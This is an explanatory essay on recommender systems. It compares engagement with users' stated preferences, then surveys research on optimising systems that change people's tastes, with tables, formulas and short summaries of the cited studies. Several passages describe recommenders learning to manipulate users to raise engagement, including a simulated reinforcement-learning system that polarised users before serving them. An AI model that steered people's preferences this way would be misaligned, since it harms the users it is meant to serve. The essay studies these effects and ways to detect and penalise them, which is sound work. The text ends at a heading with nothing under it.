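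The user views items one after another. The reflective self gets a value v from each item until it has had enough, and each item costs W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. After each item, there is a probability q that the reflective self still wants more. The impulsive self doesn't weigh anything up. With probability p, an item appeals to it and the user moves straight on to the next one, even if the reflective self has had enough. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's "moreishness". On average, as long as the visit is worth making:

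items viewed = 1 ÷ (1 − q) + p ÷ (1 − p)

value to the user = (v − W) ÷ (1 − q) − W × p ÷ (1 − p)

In both formulas, the first term covers the items the reflective self wanted and the second covers the items viewed after that. Suppose each wanted item is worth 2 and the user's time is worth 1 per item.

| Feed | q | p | Items viewed | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
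| More moreish | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 8 |

Both changes lengthen the visit from five items to eight. One cuts the visit's value to the user by more than half, while the other raises it by 60%. A platform that measures only the length of visits would consider them equally successful.

If the platform kept making the second feed more moreish, visits would grow to ten items, where they would be worth nothing to the user. Beyond that length, the user would be better off staying away and would quit. The platform would see use rise steadily and then stop without warning.

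Engagement can also mislead when impulse plays no part. A long series of instructional videos may hold someone's interest for longer than one short video that would have answered their question, but give them less for their time. But the paper also proves that maximising engagement is close to ideal for users if no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. In the model, then, whether maximising engagement serves users well depends on the kind of content a platform has. The platform needs to know which kind that is, and it can't learn this from the length of visits.

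The model also treats the reflective self's wishes as the person's real preferences. But someone who has been sensible all day may want an evening of silly videos, and the guilt they report afterwards may be a less reliable signal of their preferences than what they watched.

### Twitter's choices against the newest posts

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested whether engagement on Twitter diverges from what users say they want. They studied 806 American users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten posts that Twitter's algorithmic feed would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten newest posts from the accounts that person followed. Participants then saw both sets mixed in random order and answered questions about every post, including whether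 they wanted to be shown posts like it.

The chronological feed is a useful baseline because people choose whom to follow. Someone who follows only angry commentators will see angry posts in both the chronological and the ranked feed, and the difference between the two feeds shows what the ranking adds.

The table gives the differences in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on each measure's typical spread. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 SD is a small difference and 0.8 SD is a large one.

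| Measure | Algorithmic feed compared with chronological |
|---|---|
| Wanting to see such posts, all posts | +0.06 SD |
| Wanting to see such posts, political posts | −0.18 SD |
| Anger expressed, all posts | +0.47 SD |
| Anger expressed, political posts | +0.75 SD |
| Anger felt by the reader, political posts | +0.37 SD |
| Hostility between political sides | +0.24 SD |
| Reader's view of the other political side | −0.17 SD |

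Across all posts, people rated Twitter's choices higher than the newest posts from accounts they followed, so engagement was of some use as a guide to what they wanted. The difference was tiny, though, even though Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the algorithmic feed. But the algorithm chose much angrier political posts than those in the chronological feed, and people said they wanted them less.

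With the algorithmic feed, readers reported more of every emotion the survey covered, including happiness. The researchers had expected it to make people happier but less angry, because Twitter tests its rankings partly by whether users come back.

The researchers asked participants to rate about twenty posts in a row because they wanted more considered judgments than people make while scrolling. But an average over posts may miss the effect of a single very upsetting one. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey, and the study covers one moment on a platform that has since changed how it ranks posts.

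### A feed built from people's answers

Milli and colleagues then used the same answers to build a third feed. They scored each post 1 if the person wanted to see posts like it, 0 if the person was indifferent and −1 if the person did not want to see them. The ten highest-scoring posts formed the feed, with ties broken at random. It contained less anger, partisanship and hostility between political sides than Twitter's selection did.

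The feed based on what people said they wanted was less partisan almost entirely because it contained fewer posts from the other political side, which also made it more like-minded. It was less hostile because it left out attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common as before.

This result suggests that reflection doesn't always make people more open-minded. Milli and colleagues contrast it with earlier research on Facebook, in which ranking by stated preference reduced people's exposure to posts from their own racial or religious group. They suggest that favouring one's political side may be partly a considered choice, not just an impulse. If so, a platform can't justify showing people posts from their political opponents simply by appealing to what those people say they want.

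When two posts had the same score, the researchers ranked the less hostile one higher instead of choosing at random. This small change produced a feed with much less hostility towards the other side, without the extra like-minded content. The preference for less hostile posts came from the researchers, though, not from the participants' answers.

Nobody used these feeds. The researchers assembled them afterwards from about twenty posts per person, half of which Twitter had picked for engagement. People might welcome civil posts from the other side if a larger pool contained enough of them.

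### Values and the "For You" feed

People can also say what matters to them in general, without judging individual posts. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked whether X promotes posts that express its users' values. In September and October 2024 they recruited 715 US users, matched to the national population by ethnicity, gender and party. They measured the same 19 basic values that Jahanbakhsh and colleagues used in their sliders.

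A browser extension collected each person's "Following" and "For You" feeds, and a language model rated the values each post expressed. The researchers then examined which posts X was more likely to promote from followed accounts into "For You". The analysis therefore leaves out posts from accounts the person didn't follow, which are a large part of what X recommends.

To compare each person's priorities with their feed, the researchers ranked the 19 values by their importance to the person and, separately, by how strongly X promoted posts expressing them. A correlation of 1 would mean the two rankings were identical, −1 that one was the reverse of the other, and 0 that they were unrelated.

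On average, people's values had a correlation of −0.150 with what X promoted and 0.302 with the unranked posts from accounts they followed. People therefore tended to follow accounts that shared their values, but X's selection from those accounts slightly favoured posts that went against those values. Only the correlation with what X promoted differed by party.

| Correlation with people's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
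|---|---|---|
| What X promoted | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| What X promoted, in a second study | −0.199 | +0.037 |
| What they reposted | +0.408 | +0.284 |
| What they liked | +0.254 | +0.222 |
| What they replied to | −0.070 | +0.056 |

The second study, a preregistered replication, confirmed the gap between the parties and the mismatch for Democrats, but for Republicans the small negative correlation became a small positive one. Democrats also thought the match was weaker than Republicans did, but both groups thought X promoted their values more than it actually did.

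A correlation of −0.150 is weak and does not mean that X reversed anyone's values. X tended to promote posts about tradition, security and following rules, and to hold back posts about caring and dependability. The promotion figures seem to come from everyone's posts pooled together. If so, X's general leanings differ from what most people say they value, which is less striking than finding that the feed works against each user individually.

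### Do replies cause the mismatch?

Epstein and colleagues suspect the cause is how X treats replies. Someone replies to argue with a post that offends them. X then predicts that they will reply to similar posts, gives that prediction a heavy weight and ranks those posts higher. The person sees more of them and keeps arguing. Replies were only 6.8% of the interactions in the study, but Twitter's 2023 code weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like.

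The researchers measured what people liked, reposted and replied to, but they did not change the weight on replies to see what would happen. They say their explanation still needs a causal test. Likes and reposts made up over 90% of the interactions and went mostly to posts that matched people's values. Yet one account of the study, Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), reports that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with.

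The evidence on replies is also thin. The analysis of people's own behaviour used 961 interactions by 149 people. Only 6.8% of these, or about 65, were replies, and they were divided between supporters of different parties. With so few replies, the difference between Democrats' −0.070 and Republicans' +0.056 could easily be due to chance.

Replies are rare, so a weight of 27 doesn't mean that they dominate the ranking. If a person has a one in ten chance of liking a post and a one in 270 chance of replying, the two predictions add the same amount to its score. Replies matter most for posts that a particular person is unusually likely to argue with. This fits the proposed loop, but nobody outside X can tell how often it decides what people see. The weights also dated from the year before the researchers collected the feeds. In a later release of X's code, a reply weighs ten times as much as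 a like, according to JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*.

The difference between the parties could also come from what X users in general engage with. The posts that received the most likes, reposts and replies were closer to Republicans' values than to Democrats'. A recommender that learns from everyone's behaviour might therefore match Democrats' values less well, even if Democrats never replied to anything.

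The best support for the replies explanation comes from Nikita Bier, X's former head of product. In 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), he responded that it was "no longer true" that the system favoured replies in this way. He said predicted replies had been the largest contributor to people seeing ragebait (posts designed to provoke anger). X had then increased the weight of predicted replies to friends' posts, which Bier said reduced ragebait by an order of magnitude. Engadget's *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* (2026) covered Bier's 13 July announcement of a boost for posts between people who follow each other.

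Bier described the increase as fifteenfold, but by JOPR's reading the code adds 15 to a weight of 5, a fourfold increase. He also gave no data on ragebait, and his account does not address the difference between Democrats and Republicans. X could test the explanation by reducing the weight on replies for a random group of users and checking whether their feeds moved closer to their stated values.

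### What people say can mislead too

Economists have traditionally trusted what people do over what they say. They have good reasons, since people's answers may not predict their behaviour. People may also say what they think the researcher wants to hear, and few tell an interviewer that they want more celebrity gossip.

In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) tried to reduce this pressure by asking 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 to put together a news feed for an imaginary person instead of for themselves. The participants built feeds with more reliable sources than a comparison feed designed for engagement, and found their own feeds more satisfying. But people might pick respectable news for a stranger just as readily as they claim to want it themselves. The researchers also excluded anyone whose behaviour matched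 their stated preferences, so the study can't show how common the gap is.

Even when people answer sincerely, they can describe who they hope to become. Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, trained one recommender to predict which articles people actually wanted to read and another to predict which they would ideally want to read. The first was more likely to suggest an article about a celebrity paternity scandal, and the second an article of personal finance tips. Some of the 6,488 participants received a random article. The main comparison covers the 2,504 who received a personalised recommendation and for whom the two recommenders disagreed.

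| Result | "Actual" recommendation | "Ideal" recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed it (1–7) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off after reading it (1–7) | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent (1–7) | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again (1–7) | 3.30 | 3.48 |

Everyone had to read the recommended article before giving the last four ratings, even if they hadn't chosen it, so those ratings don't come only from people who found it tempting. According to the paper's title, ideal recommendations make users better off, but people enjoyed the other articles more, and enjoyment is a benefit too. People also rated how much better off they felt straight after reading, which doesn't show whether an article about personal finance helped them manage money better a month later. Outside an experiment, people might scroll past the recommended articles,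 which would then serve neither their ideals nor their enjoyment.

Answers are also far scarcer than clicks. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) summarises a workshop of 18 specialists, including people from seven major platforms. It lists the quantity and quality of data among the main obstacles to using signals other than engagement. The participants still saw much unrealised potential in these signals.

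### Using answers to interpret clicks

Platforms can use survey answers from a small number of users to learn which behaviour signals interest. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a survey that asks randomly chosen viewers how well a video matches their interests. Viewers agreed with only 48.3% of the matches identified by the company's earlier rules. Meta then trained a small model to predict the survey answers from the main system's predictions of likes, watch time and other behaviour. Viewers agreed with 63.2% of the new model's matches, and it identified 66.1% of the videos that people said matched their interests, up from 45.4%.

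Meta added the model's predictions to the ranking. In a test with over 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ones fell by 6.84%, and total engagement rose by 5.2%. So giving more weight to what people say doesn't always reduce engagement. However, the company asked users only about their interests, and a video can match someone's interests and still keep them up later than they intended.

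Another group at Meta found that survey answers predicted who would return to the platform the next day better than likes and other engagement signals did, especially among people with little history there. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues asked people how likely they were to return for more posts like the one they had just seen. The survey appeared after randomly chosen videos, including ones people had skipped, and the team adjusted nearly 64,000 responses from 18 countries for differences between those who answered and those who did not.

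This weakens the objection that people's statements don't predict what they do, but it doesn't show that returning is good for them. In the model of the two selves, people keep returning as long as a visit is worth slightly more than staying away, even if a feed that was easier to stop using would be worth much more.

### When to trust behaviour and when to ask

Behaviour is the better guide when people have little to regret and would struggle to explain their taste. Most listeners can't describe what makes them skip one song and finish another, and nobody can ask for a kind of music they have never heard. If the songs are about equally rewarding and none is hard to stop playing, they roughly meet the model's conditions for engagement to work well.

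Asking people what they want is more useful when they are likely to act against their own judgment, for example by staying longer than they meant to or arguing with posts they would rather not see. It is also the only direct way to learn what they want from a feed as a whole, such as more variety or an earlier stopping point in the evening. A platform can check for such conflicts by comparing people's answers with their behaviour. If a change makes people stay longer but rate their visits lower, Kleinberg and colleagues suggest relying less on engagement.

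The type of action or question also matters. In Epstein and colleagues' data, reposts matched people's values much better than replies did. Asking whether a specific video was worth the time leaves less room for wishful thinking than asking what someone would ideally watch. For political posts, neither behaviour nor stated preferences are enough on their own, since Twitter's engagement ranking brought more anger and ranking by people's answers brought more agreement.

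Choosing whom to follow is among the most deliberate things a user does, and on X the posts of followed accounts matched people's values fairly well. But as Milli and colleagues point out, people are more likely to follow accounts that the algorithm has already shown them. Over time, even a chronological feed comes to reflect the algorithm's past recommendations.

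## Why might an optimising system change preferences instead of serving them?

If recommendations affect whom people follow, they may also affect what people like. A system that maximises engagement could then succeed either by getting better at finding what people already want or by changing their tastes into ones that are easier to satisfy. A finished video counts the same in both cases, so the objective does not favour the first method over the second.

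### Three videos

Suppose a feed shows a user three videos, each on topic A or topic B. The user finishes a video on A with probability 0.5 and one on B with probability 0.4. But after seeing one video on B, the user finishes later videos on B with probability 0.9.

| | First video | Second video | Third video | Expected completions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| A, then B twice | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
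| Always B | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.2 |

A system that counts only the next response shows A every time because 0.5 is more than 0.4. A system that counts all three responses shows B from the start because B has the higher total: it loses 0.1 completions on the first video but gains 0.4 on each of the other two. The system does this even though nobody has told it to influence the user, and it needs no concept of a preference.

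Exposure can have a much smaller effect than this and still make B worth showing. Over three videos, the system gains by showing B if B's later probability is above 0.55, and over a hundred videos anything above about 0.501 is enough. But the system gains only if the user becomes easier to engage than they were before, so it would never gain by showing B if exposure raised B's probability only to 0.45.

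Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, prove a more general version. In their setting, a person can be in one of two states of mind and can't return to the first after leaving it. If the system can earn a higher average reward in the second state than in the first, then maximising total reward over a long enough period requires bringing about the change, whether topic B is chess or conspiracy theories.

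### Short-sighted systems can get there too

Trying to remove the incentive by counting only the next response may not be enough. Recommenders explore, so the system in the example might show B once to test whether it appeals to the user. The probability for B would then be 0.9, and even a system that counts only the next response would show B from then on.

Designers can also do the planning without meaning to. Suppose engineers build two short-sighted versions of the feed. One estimates the probabilities correctly and shows A. The other overrates B at first and shows B. The second version does worse on the first video, but because showing B changes the user's preferences, it wins a three-video test by 2.2 completions to 1.5. The engineers therefore keep it, and they may well conclude that it understands users better.

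Krueger, Maharaj and Leike studied this kind of selection in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (2020). Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that an algorithm causes in its own input data. For a recommender, this could be a change in people's interests or in who uses the service. A news site that promotes inflammatory articles might drive away moderate readers. Its predictions would then improve because the remaining readers are easier to predict, even if nobody's tastes had changed. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive "hidden" if the software behaves as though the incentive didn't exist.

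They tested this with a simple game in which a program either cooperates or defects at each step. A program that cooperates loses half a point immediately and gains one point at the next step. A program trained only on its immediate reward should defect, and with ordinary training the programs almost always did. The researchers then trained many programs side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large groups, the programs often learned to cooperate, although each still learned only from its immediate reward.

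A longer test period does not fully explain this, because it also happened when the researchers compared the programs after every step. They suggest that a program that cooperates now probably cooperated just before too, so it is already receiving the benefit. One common training method failed the test in three of five runs even without any selection between programs, so avoiding such selection is not always enough to make a system short-sighted.

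The researchers also simulated a news site where showing readers a topic always increased their interest in it, and readers came back more often if the top article interested them. Selecting between recommenders made predictions more accurate, but it also made readers' interests change faster and further. The extra change appeared only among recommenders that were more than 60% accurate. Less accurate ones changed readers' interests less than recommenders trained without selection did.

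Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive by rotating the programs between copies of the environment, so that the next program got the benefits of the previous one's influence. This worked in the game but not on the simulated news site. A platform could do something similar by moving users between versions during a test, so that no version keeps the users it has changed. But that would also make it harder to notice when a version was good for people in the long run.

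### Polarise first, satisfy later

Some recommenders plan ahead using reinforcement learning, which trains software by trial and error to maximise its total reward over time. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) uses the term "user tampering" to mean that such a system manipulates people's opinions through its recommendations to increase long-term engagement.

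They distinguish between a system that could learn to tamper with users' preferences and one that does. To find out whether a trained system tampers, they compare it with the system that the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on later preferences. If the two would ever recommend different things in the same situation, the trained system is exploiting its influence on preferences.

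Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated five users, ranging from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing. The system made 30 recommendations to each user, choosing each time between a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. They assumed that an article from the opposing side makes partisan users more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a probability of 75%. They based this on research in which exposure to opposing views increased polarisation.

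For roughly the first quarter of its recommendations to left-wing users, the trained system mostly tried centrist and left-wing articles to identify the users' politics. In the second quarter it mainly recommended right-wing articles, which these users rarely clicked. In the second half it recommended left-wing articles to these users, who had become more partisan. It followed the same pattern with right-wing users, with left and right reversed. It could not polarise the centrist user, so it recommended what that user already liked.

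A much simpler program, which made ten random recommendations and then stuck with the most successful source, earned similar rewards. High engagement therefore didn't require tampering, yet training consistently produced systems that tampered. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the random phase also polarised people a little. Since the researchers built the polarising effect into the simulation, their result shows that a system can find and use such an effect, but not that real users are susceptible to it.

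### How tastes might move

Whether influence pays depends on how tastes respond to exposure, and the existing models make very different assumptions. In Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, people move towards what they like and away from what they dislike. Lists of numbers of length 1 describe both the user's tastes, p, and the recommended item, q. The user's liking for the item, p · q, runs from −1 to 1. After each recommendation,

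new p = p + η × (p · q) × q, rescaled to length 1

where η is how easily the user is influenced. Suppose η is 0.1 and the user's liking for an item is 0.5. If the system keeps recommending that item, the user's liking rises to 0.54 after one recommendation, 0.83 after ten and 0.97 after twenty. Even an item that starts at 0.1 passes 0.99 within fifty. Maximising liking is therefore almost trivial in this model. The system doesn't have to learn much about the user, because it can find one thing they like slightly and repeat it.

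*When do recommender systems amplify user preferences?* (Bhagat, Kalyanaraman and colleagues, 2021), a paper by researchers at Facebook, similarly assumes that users drift slightly towards recommended items that suit them and away from others. The system recommends items with a probability that depends on their predicted appeal. In this model, preferences never settle without outside intervention. A slight initial leaning towards a category can lead the system to draw a growing share of its recommendations from it, even when such items are rare on the platform. The effect is stronger when recommendations are less random. The system doesn't plan ahead, so the amplification is a by-product of following the user's latest tastes.

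Small changes to the assumptions can stop the drift. *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (2024) adds a constant pull back towards a person's initial preferences. If that pull has a weight of 1 and the items the person clicks on have a combined weight of 0.5, their preferences settle a third of the way towards those items. More generally, the paper gives conditions under which preferences converge quickly on a single stable point.

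Samsun Knight's *Why Spotify Might Work Better If It Were Worse at Its Job* (2026) presents a model in which enjoyment of a style first rises with exposure and then falls. He thinks platforms give up on unfamiliar music before listeners have learned to like it, and repeat favourites until listeners are sick of them. His example is hip-hop, which took about two decades to become the top-selling music in the United States. An algorithm testing it on disco fans in 1978 would have found low engagement and dropped it.

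One cause in Knight's model is that platforms run tests for weeks or months, while tastes develop over years. The other is that the platform treats engagement as a measure of quality and overlooks its own part in making things familiar. It can then predict behaviour almost perfectly and still serve people badly. *Recommendation algorithms might be making your entertainment boring, new research suggests* (Dolan, 2026) describes one result, a system that alternates between two poor choices. It shows a good item until the user is tired of it, then switches to a worse one, and never detects that a rest would restore the first item's appeal.

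In Knight's simulations, moderate prediction errors made listeners better off over time, because they gave listeners breaks from their favourites and exposed them to unfamiliar styles. Too many errors made things worse. Salvador (2026) points out in *Highly accurate streaming recommendations can still leave users bored* that a platform could add variety deliberately instead of relying on mistakes, and that the model contains no data from real subscribers.

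Much like topic B, hip-hop in 1978 was unappealing at first and rewarding later. A long-horizon system would have promoted it, and Knight complains that real systems don't plan far enough ahead to do so. Planning for changed tastes can therefore look like manipulation or good curation, depending on what topic B is.

### What has to be true

The incentive to change preferences matters on a real platform only if exposure changes them in a way that benefits the platform. Only studies of people can settle whether it does, but there is some support for the idea that what people want to watch depends on what they watched recently. *When Does a Recommendation Spark Curiosity?* (2026) gives the example of a viewer who has spent a week on familiar sitcoms and finds a documentary on an unfamiliar field too big a jump. After a week of trying new genres, the same documentary would suit them better. When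 the researchers removed the extra weight their model gives to recent viewing, its recommendations became less accurate on every dataset. This evidence concerns week-to-week shifts in appetite, while critics worry most about lasting change.

The system also has to detect the effect. For this it needs only a statistical link between what it shows now and how people respond later, not a theory of the user. Suppose seeing topic B raised its probability of completion from 0.4 to only 0.56. Always showing B would then yield 1.52 completions, against 1.50 for A. A large platform could easily run a test with about 15,000 users per version, which would be enough for that difference to reach twice its standard error. It is much harder to work out which individuals are open to influence, or to notice effects that take years.

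Finally, the objective has to reward changing preferences more than the alternatives, and sometimes it doesn't. Bhagat and colleagues describe an experiment on a large video recommender that lowered the ranking of borderline nudity for people who consistently saw a lot of it. Those users' overall engagement rose by 2%. Continuing to serve their apparent taste was therefore not the best way to keep them engaged, though the experiment can't show whether the recommender had created that taste.

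A longer horizon can strengthen or weaken the incentive. In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues identify three effects:

- It gives a system time for kinds of influence that take many steps, such as teaching someone a difficult subject or gradually manipulating them.
- It makes influence with an upfront cost worthwhile, as with topic B.
- It reveals delayed harm. Clickbait gets a click now but reduces people's trust in later recommendations, so a system that counts those later losses has a reason to avoid it.

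No single horizon removes every incentive. A platform that shortens the horizon to prevent slow manipulation may get more clickbait.

### Long horizons in use

Companies use long-horizon methods. Carroll and colleagues write that YouTube explored them partly to avoid clickbait. They also cite a 2023 paper on training a "billion scale" short-video recommender to increase user retention. Kasirzadeh and Evans report that Facebook had begun to use reinforcement learning. Salvador writes that Spotify's researchers have tested systems that use early signals to estimate whether someone will keep listening to a newly discovered podcast over two months.

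These systems don't necessarily gain by changing tastes, because they could also keep people coming back by offering more variety or fewer disappointing videos. Spotify reported that, in separate tests on millions of users, a new podcast recommender increased discovery of new shows by up to 14.3%, which looks more like the remedy Knight recommends than the narrowing he fears. Even a two-month horizon is short compared with the decades it takes a genre to gain an audience.

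Evidence that a deployed system has learned to exploit preference change is harder to find. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) said that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable or manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice. It proposed that companies estimate this influence before releasing a new system.

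### Estimating and penalising a shift

In the proposal, the company first trains a model on records of what past users saw and chose, and uses it to simulate how people's preferences would develop under the new recommender. It then compares the simulated preferences with a baseline it considers fairly safe. Finally, it can train the recommender with a penalty for moving people's preferences away from that baseline.

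Carroll and colleagues used the user's initial preferences as one baseline. The other was the preferences the user would have developed with random recommendations, a stand-in for having no recommender. They scored each chosen item by how well it suited the user's preferences at the time and how well it would have suited each baseline. The penalised system maximised the sum of the three scores.

They tested this on simulated users whose tastes were points on a circle. These users partly adapted their tastes to what they expected to see. Users whose tastes lay in two regions of the circle chose more predictably, so a system could get more engagement from them. The table shows the total scores.

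| Items judged by | Short-sighted system | Long-horizon system | Long-horizon system with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Preferences after random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon system got 31% more engagement than the short-sighted one by driving users into a single region. Judged by their initial preferences, what users chose there had slightly negative value. The short-sighted system pushed users the same way, but less strongly. With the penalty, users stayed closer to both baselines.

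Engagement with the penalised system was about 30% lower than with the unpenalised one. The paper calls this reduction slight, but a company that counts a 1% increase as a success would probably disagree. The penalty also worked when the researchers trained the system on behaviour simulated by their learned model, although that model's estimates made the harmful system look better than it was.

The researchers designed the simulation so that a long-horizon system would act on its incentive to change preferences, and not every real setting will provide that incentive. Their method also requires an assumption about how preferences lead to choices. Random recommendations don't closely resemble life without a recommender, where people would search, browse or ask friends.

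Dean and Morgenstern go further and try to keep a user's tastes nearly constant. Their algorithm recommends a mixture of items whose effects on the user roughly cancel out, which is possible if the available items are varied enough. The algorithm has to learn the user's initial tastes from reactions to its recommendations, which already change those tastes slightly. Dean and Morgenstern give conditions under which it can still recover the initial tastes.

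But people whose tastes never change can't discover new things to like. Carroll and colleagues say in the 2022 paper that they don't want a system that actively keeps preferences fixed. Krueger and colleagues similarly distinguish between removing an incentive to change preferences and adding one to preserve them. They usually favour removing the incentive, because people should be free to change their minds in response to good arguments and evidence.

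### Which preferences should count?

Any penalty needs a standard for telling acceptable changes from unacceptable ones. In an example from the 2024 paper, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He doesn't want to see them, but if he does, he will become a conspiracy theorist who wants to see more. By Bob's own judgment at the time, showing them scores −100 the first time and 100 each time after that. A system that maximises the total of these scores will convert him if it has more than two steps. Asking him later whether he is satisfied won't reveal a problem, because by then he will be satisfied.

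Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding which preferences a system should serve, and find a flaw in each.

| Preferences the system serves | Main problem |
|---|---|
| Those the person has at each moment | Rewards changing them into ones that are easier to satisfy |
| Those the person ends up with | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Those the person started with | Can lock people in, even if they would have changed their minds |
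| Those the person would have had without the system | Gives up on improvements the system could bring |
| Current ones, provided the system doesn't alter how they develop | May allow the system to do almost nothing |
| Current ones, counting only the next response | Still allows clickbait and makes the system less capable |
| One set that someone has judged to be correct | Someone has to make that judgment |
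| Every set the person could come to have, none of which may lose out | Often allows the system to do nothing |

Serving a person's initial preferences can make them unhappy, even though it sounds like the safest option. In the paper's example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet. If his AI assistant encourages him, he will become one and hate it. An assistant that served his original ambition would keep him writing anyway.

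Under the requirement in the last row of the table, a system must leave the person at least as well off as they would be without it, whichever of their possible preferences is used to judge. In the three-video example, with finishing a video as the measure of value, whether showing B passes depends on what "without it" means. If the alternative is an empty screen, B passes, because the user gets something from it both before and after their preferences change. If the alternative is a default feed that shows A, B fails, because by the user's original tastes three videos on B are worth 1.2 and three on A are worth 1.5.

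One reply to this worry is that education and art also change people's tastes, and people value them for it. A rule against changing preferences would forbid a music course as well as Bob's conversion. Carroll and colleagues accept that influence can be a system's main purpose, as with a tutor or a therapy chatbot.

The purpose of the influence may matter. A teacher might keep playing a difficult piece to students because it is worth hearing, whereas a recommender keeps suggesting whatever increases later engagement. Anthony Cross, writing in the *Journal of Aesthetics and Art Criticism*, argues that streaming recommendations start with what is attractive and effortless and end up reshaping people's tastes in ways that tie them to the platform. But record labels and film studios also choose with sales in mind. A clearer difference is that a recommender adjusts to each person separately, and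 that person usually can't see what it is steering them towards, whereas someone who enrols on a music course knows that it is meant to change how they listen.

This suggests asking people about the change in their preferences as well as about the items. Someone may dislike hip-hop today but be glad to spend time getting to know unfamiliar music. Someone else may enjoy gambling videos but not want to enjoy them more. The 2024 paper's formal framework can't express such wishes directly, and Carroll and colleagues suggest adding them.

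A reasonable standard would be that the person would have agreed to this kind of change beforehand, knowing roughly what it involved, and endorses it afterwards. Bob's conversion fails this standard because he would have refused it, as does Derek's career because he regrets it. The hip-hop listener passes, provided they wanted their tastes to broaden. A platform could ask users in advance whether they want this kind of change.

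The standard doesn't resolve cases where earlier and later wishes conflict and neither clearly results from manipulation. In another of the paper's examples, Alice tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, then asks it to ignore that instruction and help her order fast food. Whatever the assistant does, it overrides something she asked for. Carroll and colleagues doubt that any theory will settle such cases, but point out that people generally help one another acceptably without one.

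## Can behavioural data tell a changed taste from a changed selection?

Anyone judging whether a change in a person's preferences was acceptable must first establish that the preferences changed. A platform's logs record only how people respond to the items it chose to show them, so when someone's clicks change, their preferences may have changed, the selection of items may have changed, or both.

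### Forty clicks against ten

Suppose a user clicks on half of the cooking videos and half of the gardening videos a feed shows them. Last month the feed showed 50 videos on each topic, so the log recorded 25 clicks for each. This month it shows 80 cooking videos and 20 gardening videos, so the log records 40 clicks for cooking and 10 for gardening. The user now seems to prefer cooking by four to one and to have lost interest in gardening, though their tastes have not changed. A recommender that learns from these counts may show even more cooking next month.

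One remedy is to divide clicks by videos shown, which gives 50% for both topics. This works if the videos are typical of their topics, but a recommender tries to pick the ones that suit the user. It can fill 20 gardening places with the most suitable videos, while the 80 cooking places may also include ordinary ones.

| What the feed shows | Clicks on cooking | Clicks on gardening |
|---|---|---|
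| 50 random videos on each topic | 25 of 50 (50%) | 25 of 50 (50%) |
| 80 random cooking videos, 20 random gardening videos | 40 of 80 (50%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| 80 ordinary cooking videos, 20 well-chosen gardening videos | 40 of 80 (50%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |

The user likes the two topics equally in every row, but in the last one the click rate makes gardening look like the favourite. Similarly, if the recommender gets better at choosing cooking videos over time, the click rate on cooking will rise without any growth in the user's interest. Better choices can also hide a loss of interest by keeping the rate steady.

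The number of items shown may be wrong too. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026), an audit of a news recommender, used records of the articles on each reader's list, which do not show whether an article appeared on screen. If a list contains 40 gardening articles but the reader sees only 20 of them, ten clicks look like a rate of 25% instead of 50%. Clicks also depend on the alternatives, since people may ignore a decent article because there is a better one beside it. *A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options* (2025) describes how to check for such errors by training a model on two sets of data that differ only in how a few items appeared, then seeing whether it infers the same preferences from both.

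Weighting can correct some of these errors if the platform records how likely each item was to appear. A click on a video that had a one-in-ten chance of appearing then counts ten times as much as a click on one that was certain to appear. But weighting can't help with a video that had no chance of appearing.

### Random videos in a real feed

A more direct solution is to show people some items at random. *KuaiRand* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes how Kuaishou did this for about two weeks in April and May 2022. The app occasionally replaced a recommended video with a random one from a set of 7,583, without telling users. The published data cover 1,186,059 of these replacements and 27,285 people, and include twelve kinds of response, such as likes and viewing time.

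Because these videos were picked at random, the recommender's skill can't explain why people watch more of one topic than another. However, the data contain only about 43 random videos per person, or about two for each of 20 topics. That is far too few to measure one person's taste, though averages over large groups can be precise. The researchers also dropped anyone who had seen fewer than ten random videos, so light users are probably under-represented. To detect a change in taste, a platform would have to repeat the exercise later with comparable videos.

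### Narrower behaviour from fixed tastes

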